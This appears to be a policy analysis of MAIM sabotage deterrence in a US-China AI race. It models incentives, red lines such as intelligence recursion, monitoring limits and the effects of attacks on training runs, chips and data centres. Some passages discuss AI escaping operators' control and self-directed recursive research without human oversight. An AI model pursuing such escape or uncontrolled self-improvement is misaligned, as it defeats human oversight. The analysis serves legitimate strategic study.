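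Delay can still destroy much of the prize if the prize comes from being first. A developer with a six-month lead falls behind if it loses a year, while one with a three-year lead can lose a year and still win. It therefore makes sense to treat k as the share of the prize that sabotage destroys, and that share is largest in a close race. This makes MAIM a stronger deterrent if the United States and China are only months apart, as Wildeford and Delaney believe. But if the two countries delay each other equally, whoever was ahead stays ahead.

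The condition about responding to costs is also less demanding than it sounds, because Abecassis does not require perfect rationality. He notes that governments are often risk-averse. In the weak case, racing offers a 42.5 per cent chance of gaining 90 and a 57.5 per cent chance of losing 10, while restraint offers a certain 20. Racing is better on average, but a cautious leader might prefer restraint.

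The same leader might gamble if he thought holding back meant subjugation. Abecassis adds that governments may let private companies continue because they fear any intervention would reduce their chance of winning. Neither kind of government is likely to make the calculation the formula assumes.

### If stopping costs as much as being stopped

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) raised a more basic objection to MAIM. A government loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or is successfully sabotaged. Halting would therefore bring "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack" (quoted in Hendrycks and Khoja), so the government might as well continue and hope that the attack fails.

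Under the inequality, this objection succeeds if restraint is worth nothing, the rival threatens no added punishment, and the government has already paid the full cost of the project. The only remaining term is then p(1 − dsk)V, which is positive unless sabotage is certain to work, so the government should carry on.

The objection weakens if the state gets some value, S, from restraint. In the strong case, denial deters if S is more than about 3.6, or about 13.6 if the government has already spent the 10. A state that gives up a dangerous training run can still use the data centre for ordinary work, whereas a missile strike would destroy both the run and the data centre. Credible assurance that rivals would also hold back would raise S further.

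But S can also be negative. If a government expects its rival to race regardless, restraint may mean submission. With S at −20, even the strong threat fails unless the rival adds a punishment of about 29. Rehman and his co-authors are right that denial alone is a poor threat against a state that gains nothing by complying, but not every state is necessarily in that position.

Here Hendrycks and Khoja fall back on their argument that threats can still slow a project or steer it towards safer methods. Steering it would mean aiming the threats at the riskiest methods, such as an intelligence recursion.

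Steering a government toward a slower method takes a much smaller punishment than deterring it from racing altogether. Suppose the government in the weak case had a slower method, led by human researchers, that had a 40 per cent chance of success and that its rivals would tolerate. That method would be worth 30, against 32.5 for the recursion. A punishment of just over 8 would make the slower method more attractive, whereas stopping the government from racing at all would take 42. Rivals would need to be able to distinguish the two methods from outside. A slower route to superintelligence also does little to reassure a state whose main fear is domination.

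Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any state would pursue dominance at all costs if it expected the full sequence of responses they describe, so they do not concede that deterrence would fail. In terms of the formula, they are betting that governments will come to believe that dsk is high and L is large.

### A one-in-four estimate

Delaney has tried to estimate how likely this is to happen. He assumes that the United States leads and that China is the saboteur, though he thinks Russia may have more reason to attack because it cannot otherwise compete. His forecast has three premises:

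1. China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. By this he means that the Communist Party would lose power or that China would cease to be a great power. He gives this 70 per cent.
2. If China expects this, it will attack American AI development and delay it by at least six months. He gives this 60 per cent.
3. If both of those hold, the United States will back down rather than risk a third world war. He gives this 60 per cent as well.

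Multiplying them gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252, or about 25 per cent.

The prospect of an American intelligence recursion is one reason to accept the first premise. However, even a superintelligence would struggle to disable every Chinese nuclear weapon before China could respond. China might also hold off on sabotage because it feared escalation or expected to keep up by stealing model weights.

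Delaney thinks the American public cares far more about avoiding nuclear war than about gaining a decisive advantage. The American government might still think China is bluffing, since many of China's past "final warnings" led to little action.

The multiplication does not require the premises to be independent, though Delaney describes them as "largely independent". The second and third probabilities are conditional on the earlier premises, so multiplying the probabilities is valid however closely the events are related. Delaney also notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. This does not invalidate the multiplication either, provided that his 60 per cent for the second premise already accounts for what China expects.

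Delaney estimates a 25 per cent chance that sabotage or the threat of it slows AI development by at least six months, which is too low on his own assumptions. His second premise already includes a six-month delay, so his figures put the chance of that at 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 per cent, whether or not the United States then backs down. His estimate also omits the case in which deterrence works best, where the United States expects sabotage and never races, so China has nothing to attack. The 25 per cent figure can't be used to judge whether a delay would last for years.

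The result is also sensitive to small changes of opinion. Lowering the probability of each premise by ten percentage points gives 15 per cent, and raising each by ten gives 39 per cent.

### What China seems to believe

The premise about Chinese beliefs is the easiest of the three to check against present evidence. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that most reports on official Chinese thinking find no sense that a moment of profound strategic disadvantage is approaching. Chinese experts mostly see the competition as gradual and think that spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model.

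The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) likewise contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. The Chinese scholar Di, in *China’s AI Strategy*, expects the contest to be decided in third countries, and wants China to win them over with low prices and open-source technology. Someone who sees the contest this way would worry about losing markets, and that is a weak reason to attack a data centre.

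Other evidence suggests greater ambition. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* cites an April 2025 speech in which Xi Jinping told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity" in AI. Xi was talking about AI in general, so this is weak evidence that he believes in superintelligence. Company founders are more explicit. *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI*, which introduces an article from the Chinese military's newspaper, quotes the founder of DeepSeek as saying "Our destination is AGI." It also reports that an Alibaba researcher admitted in January 2026 that American labs had ten to a hundred times as much compute. If Chinese leaders thought an American breakaway was possible, a gap of that size would give them more reason to fear one.

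Official concern about losing control of AI has become more visible in recent months. In October 2026, the Chinese leadership called for monitoring and emergency-response systems to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable", while also promoting its wider use, according to VOA's *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation*.

In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, went further, warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the analyst Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The article did not call for slowing down. Some readers may take it as the journal's own view. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies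 now take AGI seriously but do not yet think much about superintelligence.

Seventy per cent therefore looks too high as a description of what Beijing believes now, but Delaney meant it as a forecast. He expects Chinese awareness to grow as AI improves, and the *Qiushi* article partly supports this. The article is more about AI escaping human control than about American domination. A government that fears losing control of AI might want both countries to stop, and would be easier to satisfy with a mutual agreement than a government that only wanted to catch up.

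### Two models of a race towards catastrophe

The inequality leaves out the possibility that a successful project ruins everyone. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that, contrary to intuition, a state may not become more cautious about racing as the potential catastrophe gets worse.

Tan models two states that are close to deploying AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and brings a prize V; otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each state D. If the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are:

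- First to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. Deploying first is therefore better than following whenever V is above I/π, however large D is. But deploying has a positive expected payoff only when V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region", because there a state deploys even though it expects to lose. If the follower receives a share f of the prize, the thresholds become I/((1 − 2f)π) and (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − f)π).

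For example, if I is 10, π is 0.5, D is 100 and the follower gains nothing, the thresholds are 20 and 120. With a prize worth 100, the first to deploy expects to lose 10 but the follower expects to lose 50, so both states hurry. Doubling D leaves the lower threshold at 20 and raises the upper one to 220, so a more dangerous technology widens the suicide region without giving either state a reason to wait.

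In nuclear deterrence, a state that refrains from a first strike can expect peace, so the more destructive a war would be, the higher the threshold for attacking. In Tan's race, however, waiting does not protect an actor from catastrophe, because the rival will deploy anyway and its failure would harm everyone.

Fear can even speed up the race. If a state thinks its own system has a 50 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 40, the threshold in the example falls from 20 per cent to zero. Tan therefore expects a limited AI disaster to slow the race only if it leads governments to change the payoffs. He suggests making the first state to deploy liable for unsafe deployment, or guaranteeing the follower a share of the prize. In this example, that share would have to be about 45 per cent to bring deployment back to the level that is best for both states together.

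Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. In their model, each of two states either races or pauses. A state that pauses can still win, so pausing here means developing more slowly. The chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent if a racing state wins and zero if a pausing state wins.

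They set the value of a safe win at 1 and of a safe loss at 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Catastrophe costs D, measured on the same scale. If the rival pauses, a state does best to pause when

D ≥ (W/r)(1 − e^(−r/σ))Q − 1

and if the rival races, it does best to pause when

D ≥ ((1 − r)W/r)(e^(r/σ) − 1)Q − 1

Here r is the 15 per cent risk, σ is the uncertainty about the technology, and Q is the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice.

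In a winner-takes-all race between two equally capable states, with σ at 0.1, each state will pause if the other does, provided it considers catastrophe at least 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. It will pause alone only if it considers catastrophe at least about 8.9 times as bad. Between those thresholds, a joint pause and a race are both stable, and the outcome depends on whether the states trust each other. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, the thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 5.9.

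Unequal states may make different choices. If the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning when both make the same choice, then for D between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. The leader would then want to sabotage the laggard, which reverses the usual MAIM scenario.

The two models differ because of one assumption about what happens when a state holds back. In Tan's basic model, the risk of catastrophe stays the same because the rival deploys an equally dangerous system. In Roussel and colleagues' model, holding back lowers the risk. With two equally capable states, the risk is 15 per cent if both race, about 12 per cent if one pauses, and zero if both pause. If pausing carried the same 15 per cent risk as racing, the cost of catastrophe would cancel out in their model too.

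Tan's assumption fits the last stage of a race, when a rival is about to deploy regardless of what others do. Earlier, a government may still be able to influence its rival, so the assumption that restraint reduces the risk is more plausible. Roussel and colleagues think that growing public and expert alarm since 2023 has made a moratorium more likely. Their evidence is mostly Western, and it cannot establish whether any government rates the harm from a catastrophe above their thresholds.

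Neither model includes sabotage, which would change both. Punishment that falls only on the state that races does not cancel out, for the same reason that Tan's liability does not. And if a state can disable a rival's project, holding back no longer leaves the danger unchanged. Tan warns that close monitoring could lead a state that sees its rival about to deploy to rush out an unsafe system of its own. A state capable of sabotage could disable the rival's project instead, but doing so could start a war if the rival had nuclear weapons.

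## What would trigger sabotage, and whether rivals could see it

Before a state can carry out a threat of sabotage, it has to notice that its rival has crossed a red line. Barnett and Scher say that a state must be able to detect and respond to dangerous development in less than its rival's breakout time, the time the rival would need to advance secretly beyond the permitted level. If detection takes three months, the decision two and an effective attack one, the state needs six months in total. It could stop a year-long breakout with six months to spare, but a four-month breakout would be over before the attack began.

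How much warning a state gets depends on which activity it treats as grounds for sabotage. Making AI chips is slow and conspicuous, so choosing that activity would give ample warning, but most of the chips go to harmless uses. The use of AI systems to build their own successors is more closely tied to the danger, but it would be much harder to observe.

### Four candidate red lines

Hendrycks and Khoja would make an intelligence recursion the trigger for sabotage. Outsiders might see little sign of one, because the developer could use the data centres, chips and power it already had. The change would be that AI systems, rather than people, decided which experiments to run, and an outsider would need internal records or a well-placed employee to find that out.

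Estimates of the time left to respond vary widely. Hendrycks and Khoja assume rivals would have months or years, but Abecassis finds it plausible that a recursion would go too fast for rivals to identify it and respond. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in AI Frontiers, described a fast takeoff as one lasting "minutes, hours, or days". The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the feedback from AI into AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. If he is right, rivals would have plenty of time to respond but less reason to attack.

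States could instead forbid models that show dangerous capabilities in tests. The appendix to the original MAIM paper lists highly sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. But outsiders can test a model only after its developer releases it. Even the developer finds out late. Abecassis notes that companies have not been able to predict how good their next model will be at finding software vulnerabilities. A 2026 report by METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. By the time a test shows that a model has a forbidden capability, the weights exist and someone may have copied them.

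A red line based on capability is also hard to keep narrow, because frontier models improve at many things together. A company building the best programming assistant will probably also produce a model that is better at AI research. A rival that forbids models with that research ability would more or less forbid programming assistants too, which are ordinary commercial products.

A limit on the size of a training run, like the cap in Yudkowsky's moratorium, is easy to state as a number, but it would have to keep falling as algorithms improved. A large run takes weeks or months, so a rival that notices it early has some time to act. But from outside the building, a rival can't tell whether the chips are training one enormous model or twenty small ones. Barnett and Scher think that large pre-training runs, in which a model first learns from a mass of data, could be relatively easy to sabotage.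 If a developer needs only a little further training to make an existing model dangerous, though, other states may get no early warning.

Abecassis prefers to draw the line at the manufacture of advanced chips or at their concentration in data centres. Factories and large data centres take a long time to build, and other states can watch them go up. He accepts that stopping them would delay some of the benefits of AI.

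A greater difficulty is that companies have already built very large data centres. If a state set the threshold below their current size, it would be ordering its rival to close sites that are running. This would be compellence, which brings the problems of setting deadlines and specifying exact demands. A threshold above the largest existing sites would keep the threat a deterrent, but developers could still use today's computing capacity however they wanted.

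Barnett and Scher suggest that states could lengthen breakout times by dismantling data centres and chip plants, much as the parties to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 scrapped warships. They warn that this may not be enough once AI systems can automate AI research, because a developer that had such systems might break out quickly even with limited compute.

| Red line | What outsiders could see | Time left to respond | Main difficulty |
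|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence recursion | Almost nothing without inside information | Months to years on most projections, possibly much less | Automation increases gradually |
| Dangerous capabilities | What released models can do | Little, because the model already exists | Developers cannot predict what a model will be able to do |
| Size of a training run | The data centre and its power supply | Weeks or months, if a rival notices at the start | Better algorithms make the limit obsolete |
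| Chip manufacture or concentration | Factories, building sites and shipments | Probably years for new plants | The line covers much harmless computing, and large sites already exist |

### Advance by small steps

Schelling described a child whose parents tell him to stay out of the water. He sits on the bank and puts his feet in, then stands up, then starts wading. No step is clearly worse than what his parents tolerated a moment earlier.

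An aggressor can advance in small steps that never quite justify a response, which strategists call salami slicing. Abecassis sees this problem in the confrontations over Ukraine and Taiwan. Delaney suggests that the United States could do the same in AI by slowly enlarging its computing capacity and its training runs, so that China never saw a clear break. This can also happen without a plan, when a company releases a slightly better model every few months as part of its ordinary business.

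The condition for a rational attack helps to show when the tactic works. A rival should attack only if pkH, the harm it expects to prevent, exceeds R, the harm it would suffer in return. Suppose that H is 1,000, R is 100 and the attack has an even chance of working. An attack then makes sense once the project's chance of success passes 20 per cent. If the project advances in steps of two percentage points, each step adds only 10 to the harm an attack would prevent, which is far less than the 100 the rival would suffer in return. A rival that judges each step separately therefore never attacks, while one that judges the project as a whole attacks after the eleventh step.

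Advancing in small steps is therefore effective against governments that need a fresh provocation before they act. Many probably do, since leaders have to justify an attack to allies and to their own public, and explain why the latest step was unacceptable when they had tolerated the one before.

### Earlier lines or ambiguous ones

Abecassis argues that waiting for AI systems capable of recursion is "as late in the game as one could possibly react". Acceptable AI that writes software on its own may be only a very short step from unacceptable AI that turns the same skill into a decisive weapon. A state that drew the line at recursion would therefore need almost perfect monitoring and a very quick response. He prefers to draw it at chips and data centres, which would stop advanced AI development before it started.

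Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not require a precise line. American generals have indicated that they would respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force, and no rival has tried to find out how destructive it would have to be. Laws often use deliberately loose words such as "reasonable", and people still obey them. Delaney adds the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. NATO countries have not said exactly when they would shoot one down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew they never would.

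Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a threat to sabotage "AGI" would be too vague to influence anyone. They would start with a somewhat ambiguous line and let governments clarify it in continuing talks about how they would respond to particular developments. If the talks failed, the rival would learn from early, mild acts of sabotage that it had gone too far.

Ambiguity about what would trigger sabotage partly deters salami slicing, because it attaches some risk to every step. If each step has a 5 per cent chance of provoking an attack, a project that takes ten steps has about a 40 per cent chance of provoking one. But the developer chooses one step at a time, and each time it weighs a 5 per cent risk against an immediate gain. A cautious government might stop early, but one making a lot of money from each new model might continue.

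The analogies are also weaker than they look, because governments may doubt whether a recursion is happening at all. A national blackout would be obvious, and a radar operator can see an aircraft, so in those cases the only doubt is how the other side will react. Ambiguity also makes assurance harder, because a government that doesn't know what its rivals will tolerate can't be confident that holding back will keep it safe. Continuing dialogue would help, and I think it is the stronger half of Hendrycks and Khoja's reply.

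Abecassis argues that the plan to use threats to win access to a rival's data centres is circular. A state needs that access to know whether its rival has crossed the line, but under MAIM it can get access only by threatening to punish the rival for crossing it. The one solution he sees is to threaten assets with no clear link to dangerous AI, which he calls unprecedented and expects states to resist as blackmail.

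Hendrycks and Khoja would begin with espionage and rough lines, then draw finer ones as transparency improved. They accept that a recursion may be too close to superintelligence to serve as a line, in which case the same transparency would support earlier lines with wider safety margins. Both sides could therefore end up with earlier lines, and they disagree mainly about what has to come first. Since states would have to rely on espionage at first, the first line should be one that spies can watch, which favours Abecassis's choice of chips and data centres.

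### Whether recursion is still a distinct line

AI-assisted research, which does not count as a recursion, grew a great deal during 2026.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in March the company's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, completed 23 per cent of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By October they completed 46 per cent. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The agents handled 79 per cent of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers chose to hand over, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) also notes.

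People still supplied most of the ideas. According to Infobae, the researchers who worked on GPT-6 Astra's initial training credited every core idea to a person. That model was released in September. For its successor two months later, some of them described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's programming assistant. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that high-level planning by agents remained rare between January and August. OpenAI aims to have a fully automated researcher by March 2028.

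At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It concluded in November that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, again with much uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Human researchers still ran the work and used the models mostly as assistants. But METR also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions "will play a larger role soon", a remark that appears in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

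Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, found no disclosed system with full autonomy, meaning one that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Peter Kirgis, Andrew Schwartz, Stephan Rabanser and colleagues gave agents the research questions from two unpublished AI papers, thousands of dollars' worth of computing and six days. The original authors rejected both resulting papers. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but dropped them based on poor data, and they barely changed course after the first day. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them.

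By the strict definition, no developer is known to have started a recursion, so the line is still meaningful, but it may be hard to tell when a developer crosses it. Anthropic has its own threshold, "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by the policy writer Dean Ball, quotes a securities filing in which the company said that it "may imminently meet" this definition. A few days later Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already, in a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. If a company and an evaluator who has read its rules can disagree about whether it has crossed the threshold, a foreign intelligence service will find that even harder to judge.

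Ball, who works at OpenAI, would instead draw the line at control. He accepts AI as an important input to its own development, but wants laws worldwide against letting AI control the development of its successors without real human oversight. This distinction is closer to what people fear than any measure of speed, but it is even harder to see from abroad, since a company could have people sign off on every decision when AI was actually making them. Evidence from 2026 supports Ball's prediction in an earlier essay, *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, that the automation of AI research would not happen in one recognisable event and that nearly all of it would happen behind closed doors.

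### What a rival can see, and what it can miss

Satellite images, power connections and waste heat can show where a large data centre is and roughly how much computing it can do, but not what it is computing.

Chip purchases give earlier notice, because developers must buy chips before using them, but they are easy to misread. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, imagines in AI Frontiers that American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is actually preparing a national cloud-computing service. Scientists' movements are another clue, and Hendrycks and colleagues list scientists' professional activities among the things to watch. A team that suddenly stops publishing may have started something important, or its employer may just be protecting a product.

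Intercepted communications and stolen files are the best evidence, because they could show who or what is directing the research. Arnold thinks China can get them more easily than the United States can, because American companies have poor security and Chinese counterintelligence works under few legal limits. The leading Chinese firms tend to publish their models, though, which partly offsets China's advantage by letting American analysts study them.

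A stable standoff might require some of this poor security to continue. Barnett and Scher say that projects would have to be secure enough to keep out terrorists and other non-state groups, but open enough for rival governments to follow their progress. Delaney lists forgoing the highest level of cybersecurity among the policies a supporter of MAIM might favour. But a spy who can read a project's files may also be able to steal its methods. Arnold notes that spying to monitor a rival differs little from spying to overtake it.

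Better algorithms are the easiest thing for rivals to miss. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost considerably less, and needed much less infrastructure, than American frontier models. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said that it had surprised them. In METR's study of Anthropic, the evaluators were confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, so a rival that tracked only training compute might have missed it. Hyperdimensional mentions some sceptics who reply that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing even faster. If they are right, a rival that watched the company's total purchases would have had a better chance of noticing the acceleration.

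Developers may also come to need fewer conspicuous buildings. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect better algorithms, better chips and training spread across many sites to let developers surpass today's best models without big data centres. They also think the most advanced models at any given time may still need large clusters, which are relatively easy to monitor. So a red line at a fixed level of danger would get harder to monitor every year, even if development of the most advanced models remained visible.

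Companies also use models that they do not release. METR learned of three at Anthropic that finished training between July and October 2026. Zvi writes that anyone looking only at public models could argue that progress had not sped up, apart from a single jump. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, says that outsiders struggle to judge the rate of progress because most research happens inside the companies (quoted in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Anthropic removed much of the evidence from METR's public report, partly because that evidence could show other developers how to go faster. A rival watching for a recursion would most want to know how much of a company's research is automated and how much compute goes to experiments that AI directs, but Sarma and colleagues found that companies do not report either systematically.

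### Arnold's observability argument

Arnold argued in August 2025 that problems of this kind make MAIM unreliable. Chips and data centres are poor measures of progress towards superintelligence, and progress may come in bursts too quick for spies to follow. The work is also spread over many companies and sites. Spying may provoke the other side, as botched missions nearly did during the Cold War. He also expects disinformation, because a state that fears sabotage has good reason to pretend its research is going badly.

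He worries most about how governments would behave under this uncertainty. A state that suspects a breakthrough can wait for better evidence and risk being permanently dominated, or attack and risk retaliation over a breakthrough that never happened. Its rival knows this and may strike first because it expects to be attacked. Each government can reason this way even if neither is close to superintelligence.

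Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence more dangerous, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. That is a fair defence against the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it does not show that the threat of sabotage would deter a government that expects its project to go undetected.

Delaney expects an intelligence explosion to take long enough for China to notice, since he would find a sudden jump surprising after years of fairly steady progress. He is less sure that China would understand what it saw. Many influential people there doubt that the current kind of AI can lead to superintelligence, and predicting the effects of a new technology is harder than stealing documents about it.

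The evidence from Anthropic partly supports each side. A doubling of speed over about a year is slow enough for a competent intelligence service to detect. But METR needed eleven weeks to estimate it, even with the company's cooperation, and still could not say whether the rate had risen by a third or tripled. A foreign service without that help would presumably take longer and know less. If a breakout took only a few months, the delay could use up most of the time available to respond.

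Visibility can be improved, however. Barnett and Scher cite the Treaty on Open Skies, which let states fly reconnaissance aircraft over one another's territory, as an example of how rivals can agree to see more, though inspection by consent raises problems of its own. Arnold wants to repair MAIM rather than abandon it, by having intelligence agencies track algorithms, model designs, data efficiency, talent and energy as well as hardware, and by setting clearer thresholds for action.

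### How often an alarm would be right

More indicators would catch more forbidden projects, but they could also cast suspicion on more innocent ones. Suppose a state is watching 1,000 suspected sites, 5 per cent of which host a forbidden training run. Its analysts flag 80 per cent of the forbidden runs and wrongly flag 10 per cent of the innocent sites.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
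| Forbidden run | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Innocent site | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 alarms are correct, or about 30 per cent. The analysts are fairly good at their job, but innocent sites are so much more common that even a small error rate produces most of the alarms.

Finding every forbidden run would raise the share of alarms that are correct to only 34 per cent, while cutting the false alarm rate from 10 per cent to 1 per cent would raise it to 81 per cent. If a second source of evidence were just as accurate and entirely independent, 77 per cent of the sites that both sources flagged would have forbidden runs, but both would flag only 32 of the 50 forbidden runs. Real sources are seldom independent, because a satellite image and a power reading may both flag the same large but harmless building.

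The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on how common violations are. If 30 per cent of the suspected sites hosted a forbidden run, 77 per cent of alarms from the original single source would be correct. An alarm about one of the few companies known to be near the frontier therefore deserves more attention than one about an ordinary data centre.

An alarm that is right 30 per cent of the time is a good reason to spy more, but a poor one for launching missiles. In the condition for a rational attack, the chance of a false alarm reduces the harm that the attack can be expected to prevent by 70 per cent, and a mistaken strike could also start a war.

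False alarms also weaken deterrence. If the state attacked every site it flagged, a developer that broke the rules would face an 80 per cent chance of attack and one that kept them would face 10 per cent, so complying would lower the risk by 70 percentage points. If the state feared missing a breakthrough so much that it lowered its standard of proof, it might catch 95 per cent of forbidden runs but also flag 40 per cent of innocent sites. Only 11 per cent of its alarms would then be correct. It would catch more violators, but developers would have less reason to obey, because complying would lower their risk of attack by only 55 points.

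## What sabotage can do to an AI project

Even a state that trusts its warning of dangerous AI development needs an attack that can delay the developer long enough to matter. The delay needed depends on the size of the developer's lead.

The delays in this table are rough judgements for a large, well-run developer.

| Attack | Likely delay | How the developer recovers | What would make the damage last |
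|---|---|---|---|
| Degrading a training run | Days or weeks, longer if nobody notices | Goes back to a saved copy | Doubt about which copies are sound |
| Stealing the weights | None | Trains a better model | The thief has the chips to run its copy |
| Damaging chips | Weeks or months | Replaces them, or carries on with fewer | Replacements are unavailable |
| Cutting power | Roughly as long as the outage | Uses backup generators, then resumes | The attack destroys equipment |
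| Blocking supplies | Little at first, then months or years | Draws on stockpiles and other sellers | Few firms can make the missing part |
| Striking buildings | Months, possibly more than a year | Moves to another site or rebuilds | No other site is large enough |

### Spoiling a run or stealing the model

Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is easy to hide in a training run. The results are hard to predict even when nothing is wrong, so engineers may blame a disappointing model on bad luck. Abecassis, in his analysis for MIRI, is more sceptical because developers track a model's performance closely during pre-training. They would probably notice interference long before training ended and could go back to the last copy saved before it.

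The sabotage that is easiest to hide also does the least harm. If sabotage slows a 100-day training run by 5 per cent, the developer loses about five days, even if nobody ever notices. If it ruins the run completely but engineers notice on the third day, the developer loses three days plus the time it takes to find the cause. To delay a project by months, sabotage has to be both serious and hard to notice, or the saboteur has to keep repeating it.

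The developer is worst off if it discovers the sabotage late and can't tell when it began. Engineers might then throw away good saved copies of the model along with the corrupted ones, and add checks that slow down every later training run.

Theft ends the victim's monopoly on the model, at least until the victim trains a clearly better one, but it does not delay the victim. A state that fears domination might therefore prefer theft to sabotage, since two states with the same model are less able to dominate each other. If the state mainly fears loss of control, theft makes matters worse, because the original project continues at full speed and a second government can now run a dangerous model.

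### What Stuxnet did to Iran's centrifuges

The Stuxnet worm shows how much physical damage software can do and how quickly a victim can recover. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) found that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, in late 2009 or early 2010, and thought Stuxnet could have been the cause. Natanz had 8,692 centrifuges at its peak, so it lost 11 to 12 per cent of them. Abecassis likewise says the worm probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached.

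Even without sabotage, up to 10 per cent of Iran's centrifuges broke each year, so the plant was designed to replace them quickly. Production of low-enriched uranium rose in the three months to February 2010, though it stayed far below what the machines should have produced. A draft report from the same institute, quoted by CBS News, concluded that Stuxnet had slowed the plant's expansion but had not delayed the build-up of enriched uranium.

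Ivanka Barzashka of King's College London argued that Stuxnet may even have helped Iran, by exposing weaknesses it would otherwise have missed. Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran’s nuclear program* (2013) summarises her evidence, which includes a rise in the number of centrifuges after Iran discovered the worm. But Iran had been adding centrifuges before the attack too, so the later rise is weak evidence that Stuxnet helped.

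A developer that lost 11 per cent of its chips and could not replace them would need about 112 days to finish a 100-day run. Abecassis doubts that an attack on hardware could do much more than slow a project down. AI hardware differs from site to site and belongs to different organisations, and operators who saw the damage spreading could turn the machines off. His argument is less convincing for a single cluster of identical chips, but even there the delay would depend mostly on how soon the developer could buy replacements.

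### Cutting the power

A data centre's electricity supply may be a harder target than it looks. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University paper, examines whether American authorities could cut the power to an AI system that had escaped its operators' control, and finds that they could not count on doing so quickly. In two recent events, data centres lost their connection to the grid and kept running on backup power. The paper puts cutting power last on its list of six possible responses because it is the least precise and the most costly.

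The paper is about officials who need legal authority, and about data centres that run finished models. A foreign saboteur would not wait for a court order, and a very large training site might not have enough generators for its full load. But a training run copes with interruptions better than a bank's website does. The developer loses the work done since the last saved copy, waits for the power to return, and carries on. To cause a long delay, the saboteur would have to destroy equipment, not just switch it off.

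Colgan and colleagues also point out that the sites that could run a model are smaller, less visible and more numerous than the sites that could have produced it. Once a developer has finished a model and moved copies elsewhere, attacking the training site achieves much less.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* describes Iran's attacks of 1 March 2026 on data centres run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, as the first use of physical force against public cloud infrastructure.

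Iran's strikes hit two AWS data centers in the United Arab Emirates and landed near a third in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power, and water from firefighting caused further damage, according to an AWS statement quoted by The Stack. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) describes outages in banking, payments, delivery apps and business software across the region.

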